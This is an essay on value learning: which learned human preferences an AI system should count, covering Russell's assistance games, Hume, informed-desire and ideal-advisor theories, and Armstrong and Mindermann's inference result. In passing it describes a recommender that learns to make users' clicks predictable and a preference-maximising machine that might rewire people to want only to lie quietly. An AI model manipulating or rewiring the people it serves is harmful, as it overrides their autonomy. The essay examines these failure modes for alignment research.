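# Which Human Preferences Should AI Treat as Authoritative? Four Theories of Rational Desire

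## Why a system that learns preferences must decide which ones count

Value learning is the attempt to build AI systems that infer what people want from their behaviour, statements or feedback, and then act on the result. The alternative is to program those wants by hand. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, gives the usual reason for thinking this won't work: human values are too complex to program explicitly, and philosophers cannot agree on how to define even happiness in other abstract terms, let alone in code. Engineers build machines that learn tasks too complex to spell out, and perhaps they can do the same with values.

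People want some things because they have the facts wrong. Other desires make no sense even to their friends, come from advertising, or would disappear after a week's thought. A system that has learned all of these preferences must still decide which are authoritative, meaning which ones settle, or count towards, what it should do for the person. Philosophers were debating this long before anyone built a learning machine, mostly by asking whether a desire can be irrational.

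### What the machine learns

The computer scientist Stuart Russell developed one prominent version of value learning. In most AI work, people specify an objective and the machine pursues it. Russell thinks this is workable for board games but hopeless for the world at large, where nobody can state the objective completely and correctly. He proposes three principles instead in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are. Its information about them ultimately comes from human behaviour.

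The formal version is an assistance game. A human and a robot share one payoff function, which the human knows and the robot does not. The robot gives each candidate function a probability and revises the probabilities as it watches. If u is a candidate and a is an act that the robot observes, then

P(u | a) ∝ P(a | u) × P(u)

The middle term, P(a | u), is an assumption about how a person with preferences u would behave, and it strongly affects what the machine infers. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine that assumes perfect play assigns zero probability to that move if the player wants to win, so it concludes that the player wanted to lose. Suppose instead that the machine starts with a 99 per cent probability that the player wants to win, and assumes that a player who wants to win makes such a move one time in twenty, while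 a player who wants to lose makes it every time. After the move, the probability that the player wants to win is still about 83 per cent.

A machine that infers what a person wants from their behaviour can get it wrong, and better models of human error can correct these mistakes. But whether the machine should serve that want is a separate question.

### Dana's six wants

Take an imaginary person, Dana, who wants the following:

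- (a) to drink from the glass in front of her, which she thinks holds water but which holds bleach;
- (b) to eat tripe, which she likes, though vivid thoughts of its preparation would kill the liking;
- (c) to avoid pain, except on future Tuesdays, to which she is indifferent (when a Tuesday arrives she minds pain like anyone else, but today she would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday);
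- (d) no longer to study, a change that came after the university barred her;
- (e) to watch three hours a day of a video feed, a want that the feed's recommender, the algorithm that picks the next video, has itself raised;
- (f) to stay in her faith, a want that some courses of reflection would preserve and others would dissolve.

The tripe example comes from Hubin's *Irrational Desires* (1991), which also discusses the Tuesday example, invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit. The video feed example is more realistic. Russell argues that a recommender built to maximize clicks will learn both what its users like and how to make their clicking more predictable.

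A system that watches Dana sees her reach for the glass, order the tripe, book her painful dental work for Tuesdays, let the application deadline pass, open the app and go to services. She does all six willingly, and nothing in the log shows which of these choices reflect preferences that should count. Suppose the system also learned what is in the glass, how she came to give up on university, and how much she watched before the recommender began to influence her. Even with a very full description of her wants and their causes, it would need a rule for deciding which wants count.

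Petersen explains why it is hard for the system to learn the rule for which preferences count as well. To learn is to adjust something in response to feedback, and feedback measures the distance from some standard. A system that adjusts its goals must therefore have a further standard to adjust them against. Nick Bostrom calls that standard the value criterion, and his example is an instruction to realise whatever values he has written down and sealed in an envelope. The machine's guesses about the contents may change, but its goal of realising them stays the same. Petersen thinks that a machine might build up a learnable final value from many simpler ones, but he still lists which values it should learn as a separate, ethical problem.

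In practice, the designers choose the criterion, and hardly any wording of it is neutral. One of Petersen's examples is to do what humans would find most rewarding, and the word "would" already extends this beyond what they find rewarding now. Russell's machine serves "preferences among lotteries over complete futures", which also differ somewhat from momentary wants, since anyone who ranks whole futures ranks an act together with its after-effects. But Russell leaves open whether the machine should help the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two, and he counts preference change among the unsolved problems.

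### Preferences, desires and filters

A preference is a ranking of one outcome above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) adds that the ranking is subjective, meaning that it belongs to somebody and differs from the claim that one outcome simply is better. A desire is the state of wanting an outcome. On the most widely held account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) sets out alongside its rivals, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Much of the difficulty in inferring desires from behaviour arises because the same act can come from different combinations of desires and beliefs. Hubin suggests that a person prefers x to y if and only if their desire for x is stronger. On that reading, Dana's attitude to Tuesdays is a set of desires with odd relative strengths.

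In Hubin's example, a person's desire for a drink of water is basic, meaning that she wants the drink for its own sake. Her desire to turn on the tap is derived, since she has it only because she believes that turning the tap will produce the drink. Whether a desire is derived depends on its present connection to other desires, not on its history. Hubin imagines someone who has so often enjoyed a cool drink after turning a tap that she now wants to turn taps for no further reason. Her desire began as derived but is now basic. Of Dana's wants, only (a) is plainly derived, from thirst and a belief about the glass. She has the others at least partly for their own sake.

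In the broad sense, a filter is a rule that takes a person's preferences and returns the authoritative ones, sometimes altered or reweighted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes filtering in a narrow sense, or "laundering", which keeps some preferences and discards the rest, from refining, which replaces a person's preferences with those she would have under better conditions. The encyclopedia notes that paternalism is hard to avoid when someone else sorts a person's preferences.

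### Hume's restriction

In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, that reason can fault only the beliefs that accompany a desire. Much of the later argument accepts or rejects this position.

Hume argues that something conflicts with reason by misrepresenting the world, as a false belief does. A passion, his word for both desires and emotions, represents nothing. Being angry is a condition, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall, so it cannot be false. A passion can be called unreasonable only in a loose sense, when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist or leads a person to choose means that will not achieve the end. Even then, Hume adds, "'tis not the passion, properly speaking, which is unreasonable, but the judgment." Without such a mistake, a passion cannot conflict with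 reason. Hume accepts that it is therefore not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger, or to prefer one's own lesser good to one's greater.

He also thinks that desires based on mistaken beliefs are easy to correct. He writes that he may long for a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent, but that the longing stops once someone convinces him he is mistaken. This seems too strong as a psychological claim, since many people accept the accident figures for flying and are still afraid to fly.

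Hubin sympathises with Hume's conclusion but identifies a weak step in the argument, the assumption that only something that can be true or false can be contrary to reason. A gambler may know that each spin of the wheel is independent of the last, and care only about winning, yet bet as though the spins were linked. His action is irrational although his beliefs are not mistaken, and Hume has not shown that desires can't also be irrational without an error in belief.

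Hubin revises Hume's position to let reason assess a basic desire by its effects. A person may have reason to get rid of a desire to watch the late show every night if it wrecks things that matter more to her. But this criticism rests entirely on her other desires. Hubin still denies that a basic desire can be irrational in a way that stops it from giving her any reason to act on it. This seems to be the most defensible form of Hume's position, and the one critics now have to answer.

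### Four theories and a baseline

According to informed-desire theories, the authoritative desires are those a person would have if their beliefs were true and relevant. With such beliefs, the person might have fewer desires than they do now, more desires or different ones.

Intrinsic theories hold that some desires are irrational because of what is desired, regardless of what caused the desire or what the person believes. A filter based on such a theory therefore gives the same result for any two people who want the same thing.

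On genetic theories, a desire's authority depends on how it arose ("genetic" refers to origin, not genes). Two people can want the same thing equally strongly and know the same facts, but one person's desire can have less authority because it came from brainwashing.

Deliberative theories give authority to the desires a person would have after ideal deliberation, which requires good thinking and usually includes good information. Coherent extrapolated volition, a 2004 proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, applies this idea to humanity as a whole.

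Informed-desire theorists start from Hume's point that desires can rest on false beliefs, though some also discount basic desires, which Hume would not have allowed. Intrinsic theorists reject outright his view that basic desires can't be criticized. The other two approaches also allow criticism of basic desires, based on where those desires came from or how deliberation would affect them.

Authors rarely hold a theory of only one kind. Richard Arneson defines a person's ideally considered preferences as those she would have after thorough deliberation with full pertinent information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. This theory is both informed and deliberative. Richard Brandt is even harder to classify. In the abstract of his essay in *Preferences*, edited by Fehige and Wessels (1998), he lists seven defects that a preference may have. Some concern information, such as false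 beliefs or a failure to notice unpleasant facts about the object. Others concern origins, such as the suggestions of teachers or a generalisation from abnormal cases. His test is whether reflection on the defect changes the preference, which is a deliberative idea. The four labels are best read as names for considerations that an author can combine.

The baseline for all of them is the actual-preference view, on which preferences count just as they are. Fehige and Wessels think it appeals because it respects people's autonomy. Popeye has a reason to get spinach because he likes it. Mary doesn't like it, and a conception of reason on which she had to eat it anyway would be dictatorial. They use as a motto William James's challenge to show why any creature's demand, however slight, should go unsatisfied, unless another creature's demand conflicts with it. Few philosophers defend the view without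 qualification as an account of welfare. Fehige and Wessels, who support it, expect even its other supporters to require that preferences be somewhat consistent and that people fully understand what they want.

The unqualified view has a further problem when the machine is powerful. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) considers a machine whose goal is to maximise the satisfaction of human desires. Because one person's preferences are often incoherent and different people's conflict, the machine might satisfy desires more fully by rewiring everyone to want only to lie quietly on the ground. To rule this out, the designers must at least tell the machine to count only the desires people had before the rewiring. This already filters preferences slightly, and Muehlhauser and Helm recommend a larger filter from the family of ideal preference theories.

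### Filters that define and filters that give evidence

Any of these filters can be used in one of two ways. The output of a defining filter is authoritative because it is, by definition, what is good for Dana. An evidential filter only indicates what is good for her, and its output can be wrong.

Hubin describes a friend who wants to make money on the stock market and plans to buy shares in a company that, unknown to her, is about to crash. He argues that she ought not to buy the shares because she wants to make money and buying them would lose it. She would also lose the desire to buy if she knew the facts, which is a good sign that she ought not to buy but doesn't explain why.

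The difference affects how a machine should treat its own conclusions. A system that could perfectly compute the output of a defining filter would have nothing left to be uncertain about. If the filter were evidential, the same system would still have reason to consider other evidence, since Dana's protest or a doctor's opinion might outweigh the filter's output.

Suppose that full information about some subject would, through a quirk of brain chemistry, give a person a bizarre new craving. If full information defines her good, the craving is now part of it, and most people would take that as a refutation of the definition. If full information is only evidence of her good, the case shows that the method sometimes gives the wrong answer, and the next question is how often.

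## Informed-desire theories and the correction of false beliefs

The idea that a person's good is what they would want if they knew more goes back at least to Henry Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). Sidgwick starts from Hobbes's view that people call good whatever they desire, and objects that a man may want champagne that he knows will disagree with him, or revenge when he knows that reconciliation would serve him better. Sidgwick thinks the man foresees the bad effects but doesn't feel them in advance, so the forecast has too little influence on what he wants now. He therefore considers defining a man's future good as what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him and adequately imagined what they would be like.

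The economist John Harsanyi, in a chapter of *Utilitarianism and beyond*, edited by Sen and Williams (1982), defines a person's rational wants as those they would have if they had all the relevant facts, always reasoned as carefully as possible, and were "in a state of mind most conducive to rational choice". The philosopher James Griffin, in *Well-Being* (1986), ties a person's welfare to the desires they would have if they appreciated the true nature of what they desire.

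All three definitions require more than removing false beliefs. Sidgwick's champagne drinker, for example, has no false belief to remove. But none of the definitions specifies how much the extra information may change a person's desires, and an AI system built on this idea would have to settle that question.

### Belief correction and exposure

On one reading, which can be called belief correction, the filter leaves a person's basic desires alone, replaces their false beliefs with true ones, and works out what they would then want as a means to satisfying those desires. Harsanyi's later paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* allows for something similar. It distinguishes unreasoned preferences, which it connects with psychological learning, from reasoned preferences, which it explains with a "factual-assumptions model". If a preference depends on a factual assumption, correcting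 the assumption should correct the preference.

The other reading is exposure, in which the person takes in the facts fully and vividly. Whatever they then want is authoritative, even if their basic desires have changed in the process. Sidgwick's demand for imagination and Griffin's demand for appreciation both suggest this reading. Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) had already based its test of rational desire on repeated exposure.

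Dana likes tripe and has no false beliefs about it, so belief correction leaves her taste in place. But exposure removes it, because picturing how cooks prepare tripe would put her off, even though she wouldn't have discovered that she was wrong about the flavour.

Only exposure theories face the objection that full information could give someone a bizarre craving. Belief correction cannot add or remove basic desires, so it would not create the craving, but it also leaves foolish or implanted basic desires in place. Exposure can remove some of these, but it requires a person who can absorb an enormous amount of information and still judge well, which the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati doubt is possible.

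### The glass, step by step

Belief correction has a precise form in a model that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published in 1977, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. The model uses possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things might turn out. A person assigns each world w a value u(w). The utility of an act X is then the average value of the worlds in which she does X, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is, given that she does it:

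U(X) = Σ P(w | X) × u(w)

When the person learns something, the probabilities change and the values of the worlds stay the same. Correcting false beliefs requires this separation of probabilities from values.

For Dana's glass, three kinds of world are enough. Suppose that drinking water is worth +1 to her, drinking bleach −100 and not drinking 0. She thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the glass holds bleach, so for her

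U(drink) = 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−100) = 0.899

This is more than 0, so she reaches for the glass. The system has seen somebody fill it from a bottle under the sink and puts the probability of bleach at 0.95. With Dana's values and the system's probabilities,

U(drink) = 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × (−100) = −94.95

The corrected preference is to leave the glass alone. The system did not need to be nearly so confident, since drinking scores below zero as soon as the probability of bleach exceeds 1 in 101. (Jeffrey's original model covers only the case in which a person becomes certain of something, which here would give −100. A probability of 0.95 needs a more general rule for revising beliefs, which the encyclopedia notes is available.)

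The system replaces Dana's beliefs with its own, which may also be false, so the result is only as good as the system's beliefs. Yudkowsky describes the procedure similarly in a comment on a LessWrong essay co-written by the forum user crazy88. The AI models how a human decides, separates the human's terminal values (roughly, basic desires) from their beliefs about the world, replaces those beliefs with its own, and runs the model again. He thinks this solves the bleach case, provided the AI is much more intelligent than the human. He also expects an accurate model of human decisions to be very messy, which makes the separation hard.

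Changing the probabilities can alter how much someone wants an outcome, as well as the means she chooses. In an example from the encyclopedia, how much someone wants to win a trip to Florida depends on what weather she expects there, although winning the trip has no effect on the weather. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that addiction, fashion and the effects of advertising could all be explained by stable underlying preferences and changes in prices, income or information. If they were right, belief correction would cover much more than it seems to. The encyclopedia casts doubt on this, because models in which only beliefs change are quite restrictive. People also seem to change what they care about as they grow up, and it would be odd to describe all of that as learning facts.

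### Why an informed self has the wrong wants

Learning the facts can also remove desires that a person ought to keep. In the LessWrong essay's example, someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up when it starts. A fully informed version of her already knows the time, so it has no desire to look it up. If what is good for her is whatever the informed version wants for itself, then looking up the time does her no good, which is absurd.

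Suppose seeing the film is worth 10 to her and the effort of looking up the time subtracts 1. If she guesses, she has a 40 per cent chance of arriving on time, so guessing is worth 4 and looking it up is worth 9. Her informed self will arrive on time either way, so not looking is worth 10 and looking is worth 9. She wants to look only because she doesn't know the time, and the idealisation goes wrong by removing that ignorance.

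In 1986, Peter Railton proposed a repair in which the informed self considers what the actual person should want, given her situation and everything she doesn't know, rather than what it wants for itself. He describes a person's good as "what he would want himself to want" from a standpoint that is fully and vividly informed and free of errors in thinking. Rosati named views of this kind ideal advisor theories. The advisor would want the actual filmgoer to check the time, because she will probably miss the film otherwise.

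The repair works but leaves a problem, because a fully informed advisor also knows whether this particular guess would have been right. If she was going to arrive at seven anyway and the film starts at seven, the advisor would see that checking is a waste of effort. Defenders of the theory therefore have to decide whether her good depends on how things will turn out or on what was sensible given her evidence. An AI can often avoid the issue by telling her when the film starts.

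### One act, many explanations

The calculation for the glass used Dana's values and her beliefs as separate inputs. A system that learns from behaviour observes only that she reaches for the glass, and has to infer both from that.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how little behaviour alone can establish. They split a person into two parts. The reward function, R, describes what she wants. The planner, p, is everything that turns what she wants into what she does, including her biases, her false beliefs and the limits of her foresight. Together they produce her policy, π, which is what she would do in each situation:

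p(R) = π

They then suppose that the observer already knows the whole policy. Even so, for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. A planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy is enough to prove this. Dana's behaviour is therefore compatible with her wanting anything.

Their poker example shows that the alternatives can be less contrived. Alice holds a full house. Bob can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens, which is unlikely given the cards, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and judge from the cards that Bob probably has the weaker hand. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has the stronger hand. Either way, she acts rationally on her estimate of his hand. Her rewards under the two explanations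 are exact opposites, so an assistant that believed the wrong one would work directly against her.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists do when many fit the same data, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any explanation of Dana's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it, so one of the shortest describes someone who has no wants and just does what Dana does. Another describes someone whose only reward is for doing exactly what Dana does at each moment. One can also reverse any sensible account of her, so that she wants the opposite of everything and is perfectly bad at getting it. The reversed account produces the same behaviour, and its program is hardly any longer.

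A realistic account of human bias takes more information. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would need to include how strong that effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is less secure than the theorem, because it is a conjecture and depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language. But the reversed explanation is enough by itself to defeat an appeal to simplicity alone.

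People infer what others want, often correctly, and tend to agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that did not come from observing behaviour. They call these assumptions normative because they include views about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational.

### What has to be added

*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives examples of such assumptions. One is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Another is an instruction to remove any unconscious prejudices and fears from what a person seems to want, which is already a filter in the sense used here. So a designer can't always find out what Dana wants before deciding which wants count, because finding out may already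 involve part of that decision.

Economists have faced a version of this problem for decades, and Rawat and Rust (2026) survey the solutions in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. (Inverse reinforcement learning is the machine-learning term for inferring rewards from behaviour.) Even when someone plans well, their choices alone do not determine both their rewards and their beliefs, so researchers make a further assumption. A common one is rational expectations, which says that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities.

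This assumption would be disastrous for Dana. If she shares the system's estimate that the glass very probably holds bleach, and she reaches for it anyway, then drinking must look at least as good to her as not drinking. With water still worth +1, drinking bleach must be worth at least about −0.05 to her, so the system would conclude that she hardly minds bleach. A filter meant to correct false beliefs can't rest on the assumption that nobody has them.

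Other restrictions work better in the right setting. Researchers studying professional tennis assumed that servers want to win the game, which let them infer the servers' beliefs about where to serve. Another approach fixes the reward of one action in every state, which determines the other rewards. Rawat and Rust warn that if the fixed value is wrong, the model can fit past behaviour perfectly but mispredict what people will do when circumstances change. Observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments can also help, because it determines the person's rewards if they plan in the assumed way. This does not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because they do not assume that we know how people plan.

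*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews proofs that a wrong model of how people plan almost always leads to wrong rewards, and that in some settings a tiny error in the model can produce an almost unlimited error in the rewards. The paper's solution is to collect behaviour on tasks whose rewards are already known and train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour. On simulated robot tasks, this worked about as well as the demonstrations allowed, even when they were very poor. The method requires that people behave the same way in training and in use, and that someone can label the correct rewards. Someone can do that for reaching and picking things up, but it's hard to see who could do it for Dana's faith.

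More recent methods mostly use richer assumptions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates language models' preferences together with several kinds of error in their choices, including short-sighted planning, a habit of repeating earlier choices, and occasional lapses. The researchers supplied the list of possible errors. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) examines how far a system can recover someone's values from their feedback if it already has a correct model of their beliefs, and then relaxes that condition.

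*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) takes its starting assumptions from a language model. In one test, the model wrote 20 hypotheses about what a simulated office worker, Alice, likes to eat, and the method weighed them against her choices in four scenes. It gave a probability of 0.371 to the two hypotheses that matched her true tastes, compared with 0.047 when the researchers asked the model directly. This probably works because language models learn from text in which people constantly explain one another's behaviour. If so, the method still relies on normative assumptions, which the model absorbed from human writers.

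Belief correction is most practical when the goal is obvious. In *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined real coding sessions and judged about 47 per cent of users' instructions to be incomplete or wrong for the task. The AI agents noticed and adapted in only 19.1 per cent of those cases. In a typical example, a user sees an error about a missing package and asks the agent to reinstall it, but the package is already installed and the program is running in the wrong environment. They then built 390 test scenarios around mistaken beliefs. Telling models to work out what the user believed and use it in their answer generally improved the solutions, by an average of 13 points for GPT-5.6-Sol. A language model wrote the mistaken beliefs and another graded the answers, though human graders largely agreed with it. These results suggest that models can often correct a belief but need prompting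 to do so. They don't show that models can tell a mistaken belief from an unusual desire, because the scenarios were all built around mistaken beliefs.

### Wants that explain other wants

The structure of a person's wants can also help an AI system interpret their actions and detect their false beliefs. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) begins with a man who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. If the system already knows that he hates anchovies, the second explanation becomes much more likely.

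We can use the same reasoning to infer one want from another. De Font-Reaulx has never had a chance to show by his behaviour that he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but anyone who knows that he values his health can work it out. Much of what people want is like this, including wants about disasters that have never happened. A system that stores only a ranking of outcomes doesn't record how wants are connected. It may record that Miriam wants a flu vaccine and wants to avoid flu, but not that she wants the vaccine in order to avoid flu.

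De Font-Reaulx's formula keeps the two apart. The value of an outcome o is its value for its own sake, r(o), plus the difference that the person expects it to make to other things she cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

The impact on x is the expected value from x if o happens, minus the expected value from x if it doesn't. The probabilities come from the person's own beliefs, so a system that knew r and the connections could correct a belief and recompute every want that depends on it.

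De Font-Reaulx ends with the example of a person who values smoking because she falsely believes that it hardly affects her health, and who would not smoke otherwise. Suppose that the pleasure is worth 5 to her and a serious illness −100. If she thinks smoking raises her risk of illness from 10 to 11 per cent, the value of smoking to her is 5 − 1 = 4. If it really raises the risk to 30 per cent, the corrected value is 5 − 20 = −15. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should then help her to smoke.

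The calculation is the same as for the bleach, yet many people who would snatch away the glass would hesitate to hide the cigarettes. One reason may be that there is plenty of time to tell the smoker the facts and see whether she quits. If she believes them and keeps smoking, the assumption that she would stop was wrong, and so was the estimate of how much she values the pleasure.

The argument makes value learning look more manageable, but it doesn't remove Armstrong and Mindermann's obstacle. It relies on a fairly modest normative assumption, that people connect their wants in a roughly rational way. Reasoning back from a derived want to a basic one is also uncertain, since Miriam may want the vaccine only because her employer insists on it. An AI would still need evidence about people's basic wants, because knowing how wants connect isn't enough to predict that someone likes tripe.

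### What the filter does with Dana's wants

Suppose the system has somehow separated Dana's values from her beliefs. Correcting her beliefs then rules out (a), drinking from the glass, and keeps (b), the tripe. It also keeps (c), her indifference to pain on future Tuesdays, because that indifference rests on no factual mistake. She knows the pain will hurt and that she will mind it when it comes.

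The result for (d), her loss of interest in studying, depends on why she lost it. If she falsely concluded from the university's decision that she had no ability, correcting that belief may bring the desire back. If she simply stopped caring, there is no false belief to correct. The same reasoning applies to (e), her three hours of videos. If she watches because she wrongly thinks the feed keeps her well informed, correcting that belief may weaken the want. If she just likes watching, the want stays, regardless of how the recommender produced the liking.

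Her faith, (f), is awkward for a different reason. If she wants to stay in it for the company and the music, correcting her beliefs doesn't change that desire. But if she wants to stay because she believes that God exists, the system has to replace her probability with its own, and few people would want a machine to settle that question for her.

Exposure also rules out the desire for the glass, and it removes the taste for tripe. A vivid enough picture of next Tuesday's agony might end the Tuesday indifference, but someone who stayed indifferent after picturing it would pass the test. Learning in detail what student life is like might revive Dana's wish to study, but dwelling on the university's refusal, which is also among the full facts, might extinguish it again. Seeing exactly how the recommender raised her viewing might put her off the videos or only interest her. Whether her faith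 survives depends on how she takes in the facts, which a requirement to be fully informed doesn't specify.

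## Whether anyone could be fully informed and still judge

The exposure reading requires Dana to take in fully what each of her options would be like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this approach is unworkable. He doubted that any single point of view would let one person judge all the lives she might lead, even if she had a better memory or more time to think.

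Sobel did not give up on informed desires. He later explained their appeal in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) by comparing the process of informing someone's desires to an ice cream tasting. A careful tester has people cleanse their palates between flavours, makes sure they are equally hungry each time and varies the order. These steps are meant to give each taster an accurate idea of every flavour, and the tester needs no prior opinion about which one the taster ought to prefer. Similarly, Sobel thinks that someone who wants an option because she pictures it wrongly does not really want that option as it is. She needs what Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual".

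The tasting works because a glass of water returns the taster to roughly where they started. Living a life may change someone for good.

### The two premises

Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013) set out Sobel's 1994 argument in the LessWrong essay that supplied the film example. The argument's two premises are that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.

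Sobel illustrates the second premise with first kisses. Suppose someone wants to compare all the first kisses she might have. After the first few, she can no longer find out what another would have been like for a person who had never kissed anyone.

Together the premises rule out an ordinary comparison. Suppose Dana must live both A and B to judge them, and living either one changes how the other feels. Whichever she lives first distorts her experience of the second, and if she lives only one, she has nothing to compare it with.

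The first premise is easier to doubt, because nobody needs to try a life of daily beatings to rank it below a quiet life with books. But Sobel's argument requires only that there are some lives people can't rank without trying them, and that people sometimes have to choose between those lives.

Living a life may also be a bad way to judge it. In his comment on the essay, Yudkowsky says that if he were addicted to heroin he would think it a great idea, and he doesn't want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him any. He would rather the AI predicted his experiences in each life and judged them by something closer to his present values. This is sensible about heroin, but it gives a lot of authority to his present values, which exposure was supposed to be able to correct.

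### Choices that change the chooser

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* discusses major life decisions that make Sobel's premises look less far-fetched. A transformative experience, in Paul's sense, teaches a person something she could not have known without having it, and it may also change what she cares about.

Becoming a parent is a common example. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) writes that he has struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child. He dislikes the thought of having less time for his friends, but he has watched some of them become parents and start to value time with their children more than time with him. Other parents can tell him much about what to expect, though Paul thinks such testimony has limits.

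The two effects of a transformative experience create different problems for an AI. With records of enough parents, it might predict far better than Pettigrew can how he would feel as a parent. But an accurate prediction doesn't settle whether to judge parenthood by the values he has before the child arrives or by those he would have afterwards.

Waiting to see whether he approves afterwards won't settle the question either. In a later paper on nudges, Pettigrew describes a worry that Paul and Cass Sunstein raised in 2019, that someone nudged into a life-changing decision may approve of the nudge only because it changed their values.

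### Forgetting each life before the next

Sobel considers a way around the second premise. An advisor lives one of Dana's possible lives, loses all memory of it, and lives the next with a fresh mind. She repeats this until she has lived them all. Then all her memories return and she ranks the lives.

His first worry about this amnesia model is that suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it. Suppose Dana spends one of the lives as a nun and finds the silence full of meaning. The advisor who recovers that memory also remembers being a trial lawyer, a farmer and much else, and the silence may now seem dull to her. She could trust her present reaction or her memory of how it felt at the time, and the model gives no reason to prefer either.

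Sobel also worries that the process might drive the advisor mad. A defender can stipulate that the advisor stays sane, but perhaps anyone similar enough to Dana to speak for her would go mad. In that case, the stipulation leaves no suitable advisor.

This second worry seems weak if the advisor is a computer program, since a program might store a thousand lives without distress. But such a program is less like Dana, and the advisor's opinion mattered because the advisor was like her.

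### Too many advisors

Sobel's other two objections do not depend on amnesia. Dana's outlook changes as she gets older, so a fully informed version of her at twenty may disagree with a fully informed version at sixty. Sobel calls the result a "discordant chorus". Picking one age seems arbitrary. Perhaps full information would bring all the versions into agreement, but someone would have to show that, and it seems unlikely. The remaining option is to combine their opinions, which requires a way to weigh one version's preferences against another's.

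Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, adds that even a single advisor may keep changing her mind, because however much she has experienced, the next moment will bring a new experience.

In the last objection, Dana's advisor has known abilities and pleasures far beyond Dana's. The advisor might see Dana's life as most people would see their own after a severe brain injury, and conclude that Dana would be better off dead. Sobel accepts that death is sometimes good for a person, but he objects that the advisor would be reacting to how far Dana's life falls short of the advisor's, which is a poor measure of how good Dana's life is.

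The reply that the advisor should recommend raising Dana to the advisor's own level works only if someone could do it, and an assistant helping Dana choose a university course can't.

Yudkowsky has a better reply. He suspects the objection arises because people typically mind a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as much as they enjoy an equal gain. Such judgements depend on the starting point and can be inconsistent, so an AI has to remove this asymmetry anyway to derive a consistent set of values from Dana. The resulting advisor would not experience Dana's life as a loss. With an accurate model of Dana, it would also know how much pleasure an ordinary improvement would give her.

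This probably deals with an advisor who is merely biased by the contrast, but an advisor who has come to care mostly about things Dana can never have is harder to fix. Shemmer points out that requiring the advisor to be benevolent would make the theory circular. Being benevolent towards Dana means promoting her well-being, and the advisor's wishes were supposed to determine what her well-being is.

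### Whether the advisor still speaks for Dana

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, and that an ideal advisor's wishes may not. In a review of Rosati's article, Norlin (1995) gives the example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor must be able to empathise with her friends to appreciate how this makes them feel. But if the actual person has no empathy, the advisor's wishes may move her no more than the tastes of an imaginary self who loves chocolate would move someone who hates it.

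Rosati's second argument is that an advisor who could fully appreciate every life might have no personality left on which to base a preference. Norlin's example is a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Normally, a person must already be fairly sympathetic to appreciate the first life and fairly obtuse to appreciate the second. An advisor who could switch completely between these dispositions would have no settled character to judge from.

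Norlin thinks Rosati makes such an advisor hard to imagine but does not prove her impossible. The objection also applies only if "full information" means everything there is to know about the options. If it means everything the person can know, the advisor can keep something like the person's character. This seems right, but it is a real concession, because the advisor may then be unable to appreciate some of the lives she is comparing.

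Sarch (2010) also challenges the first argument's premise that something can be good for a person only if she is capable of caring about it. He argues that none of Rosati's five arguments shows this. Shemmer reports that Rosati herself had doubts. She allowed that the advisor need not be the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as the advisor's point of view addresses the concerns that made the person seek advice.

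Rosati also objects that informed-desire theories identify a person with her current motives, and so cannot properly handle the question of what kind of person to become. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that a person's ideals are among her motives. If Dana wants to be more patient than she is, her advisor can take that into account. But this answer helps only with changes she already wants, and parenthood may give people ideals they never had before.

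### A parliament of one person's versions

Muehlhauser and Williamson reply to Sobel by treating a person's informed wishes as evidence of what is good for her, not as the definition of it. They discuss personal CEV, which applies Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition to one person. Personal CEV only has to be accurate enough to lead to a good future.

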